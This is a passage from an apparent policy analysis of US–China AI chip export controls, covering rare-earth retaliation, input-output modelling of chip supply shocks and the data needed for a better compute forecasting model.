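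Lost research would narrow the gap between the United States and China, but only after a delay. Dean forecasts that chips will become 1.35 times as efficient each year. If less research lowered that factor to 1.30, new chips would be 17 per cent weaker than forecast after five years. If the entire American stock were weaker by that much and China's were not, China's lag would shrink by just under two months.

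### Retaliation through rare earths

China can restrict exports too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that chipmakers need in small amounts, for example for the magnets in their machines. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought these could mean "lights out" for the American AI boom, according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*. Asia Times reports that China modelled the rules on America's own and required licences even for products with traces of Chinese material. In November, China suspended the controls for a year as part of a trade truce.

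American chipmakers depend on China more than their suppliers' locations suggest. They spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, 95 per cent of it with companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. But Liang and Wang (2026) report in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* that those regions make only 68 per cent of the goods. Slightly more than 5 per cent of the goods come from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

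That 5 per cent is only about $1.4 billion a year, but cost is a bad measure of the possible damage, because a factory that cannot replace a cheap material may have to stop a production line worth thousands of times as much.

Chinese controls are also partly offset. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency pod rare earth export controls*, Chris McGuire points out that rare earths trade on a secondary market that Beijing cannot monitor very well. Experts disagree about whether the threat will grow. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected each round of mineral restrictions to be more damaging and harder to offset than the last. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

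Both could be right if Beijing moves on to other goods. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes rare earths as China's cheapest weapon but says China has more durable leverage in hundreds of intermediate goods. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, names circuit boards as one of them.

Retaliation could narrow the gap within months, once factories had used up their stocks, but its direct effect on compute would be modest unless it lasted. In IFP's figures, the United States adds about 19.6 million H100e in 2026. Losing a quarter of that would shorten China's lag by about a month and a half at 3.4-fold growth. The actual reduction would be smaller because China would also lose some imports from the same factories.

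Retaliation may matter more through its effect on American policy. If the threat of retaliation persuades the US government to approve more chips or tolerate rentals, the original supply cut shrinks. A forecaster who assumes the control is permanent will miss this, even with a perfect estimate of the offset share.

### How a chip shock spreads through an economy

A large chip shortage would also affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. Economists trace such effects with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

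Imagine that electronics makers spend 20 cents on chips for each dollar of output. Machinery makers spend only 1 cent on chips directly, but they also spend 10 cents on electronics, which contain chips:

1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3 cents

Machinery therefore depends on chips three times as much as its own purchases suggest. For a whole economy, let the matrix A hold what each industry buys from every other per dollar of output. The total requirements are then:

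(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

I represents the output itself, A the inputs that go into it, A² the inputs to those inputs, and so on back through the supply chain.

A country's exposure also depends on its mix of industries. If electronics make up 10 per cent of a country's output and machinery 20 per cent, chips account for 2.6 cents per dollar of output (0.10 × 20 cents for electronics plus 0.20 × 3 cents for machinery). In a country where the shares are 4 and 10 per cent, the figure is 1.1 cents. The first country is 2.4 times as exposed, even though each industry uses the same amount of chips per dollar of output in both countries.

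In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study in which Daniel Carey uses this method to model a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China's large manufacturing sector is probably a major reason. Such studies need data that separate chips from other electronics, and the OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* provides them.

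The 2.7 figure covers chips of every kind, including the ordinary ones in cars and washing machines that the AI controls do not cover. It is therefore not a compute ratio, and multiplying the American compute advantage by it would be a mistake. It is more useful for forecasting the effects of a war or a total break in trade than those of a ban on the H200.

A general chip shock would affect AI partly by reducing the money available for it. Suppose it cut American AI spending by 5 per cent and Chinese AI spending by 2.7 times as much, or 13.5 per cent. The ratio of American to Chinese spending would rise by about 10 per cent, which would add less than a month to the lag even if the change lasted long enough to affect the whole stock. The direct loss of AI chips from Taiwan would matter much more and would harm the United States severely, because TSMC makes most of the chips American companies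 use.

Bloomberg Economics has estimated that a war over Taiwan would reduce GDP in the first year by 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States, a ratio of 1.7 (Insurance Journal, 2026). This is lower than Epoch AI's ratio, probably because a war would also stop trade and shipping, which would hurt both countries. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, Bloomberg Economics used input-output tables in an earlier version to trace the effects of the chip shortage on other industries, such as metals when carmakers produce less. It used a separate trade model for sanctions and tariffs.

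Simple input-output models assume that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. This exaggerates the damage from a supply cut over several years, because companies find substitutes. The models can also understate the damage over a few weeks, because a missing one-dollar chip lowers a car's value to its maker by far more than a dollar.

Which country is more exposed also depends on the product. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that the United States is disproportionately exposed to suppliers of processed materials, especially in China. A chip shortage may therefore hurt China more, while a shortage of the materials used to make chips may hurt the United States more.

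### What a better model needs

Few models let governments respond to each other. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tries this by having language models play 13 actors that react to the 2022 chip controls. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none with members from both the American and Chinese sides. The simulated Chinese government even preferred to keep the controls, because they justified its push for self-reliance. These results are an interesting source of scenarios but weak evidence, because the researchers gave each actor its documented history and motives in advance. They also include no chip quantities that a compute forecast could use.

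A useful model could be much simpler. It needs a price for chips in China that rises when supply falls short, and rules for how each group responds to that price and to policy:

| Feedback | Data that could help to fit it |
|---|---|
| Smuggling rises with the grey-market price and falls with enforcement | Monthly prices of banned servers, seizures, gaps in customs records |
| Rentals respond to prices and access rules | Licence applications and cloud companies' customer reports |
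| Chinese production responds to investment after a delay | Equipment spending, memory yields, opening dates of factories |
| Denied chips go to other buyers when factories are full | Chipmakers' sales by region, delivery times, unsold stock |
| Efficiency rises under scarcity and then spreads | Training compute of Chinese and American models with equal capability |
| Each government responds to the other's restrictions | Dates of new rules, licences, import approvals and retaliation |

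Data on rentals are the worst. Published training code helps a little with data on efficiency. Gupta and colleagues narrowed down which chips Tencent used from code alone, because the code relied on a communication library that works only on Nvidia's chips and a function that Nvidia offers only on its data-centre models.

Only a handful of major rule changes have occurred since 2022, too few to estimate every response separately. Several happened while demand for AI was growing fast, so a rise in smuggling after a new rule does not show that the rule caused it. Forecasters will have to use wide ranges for most of these responses and check how much each one changes the result.

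Researchers can use the American rule on remote access to measure one response properly. If they record grey-market prices, rental prices and orders for Chinese chips before and after the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, they can estimate how much of the lost rental compute other channels replace.
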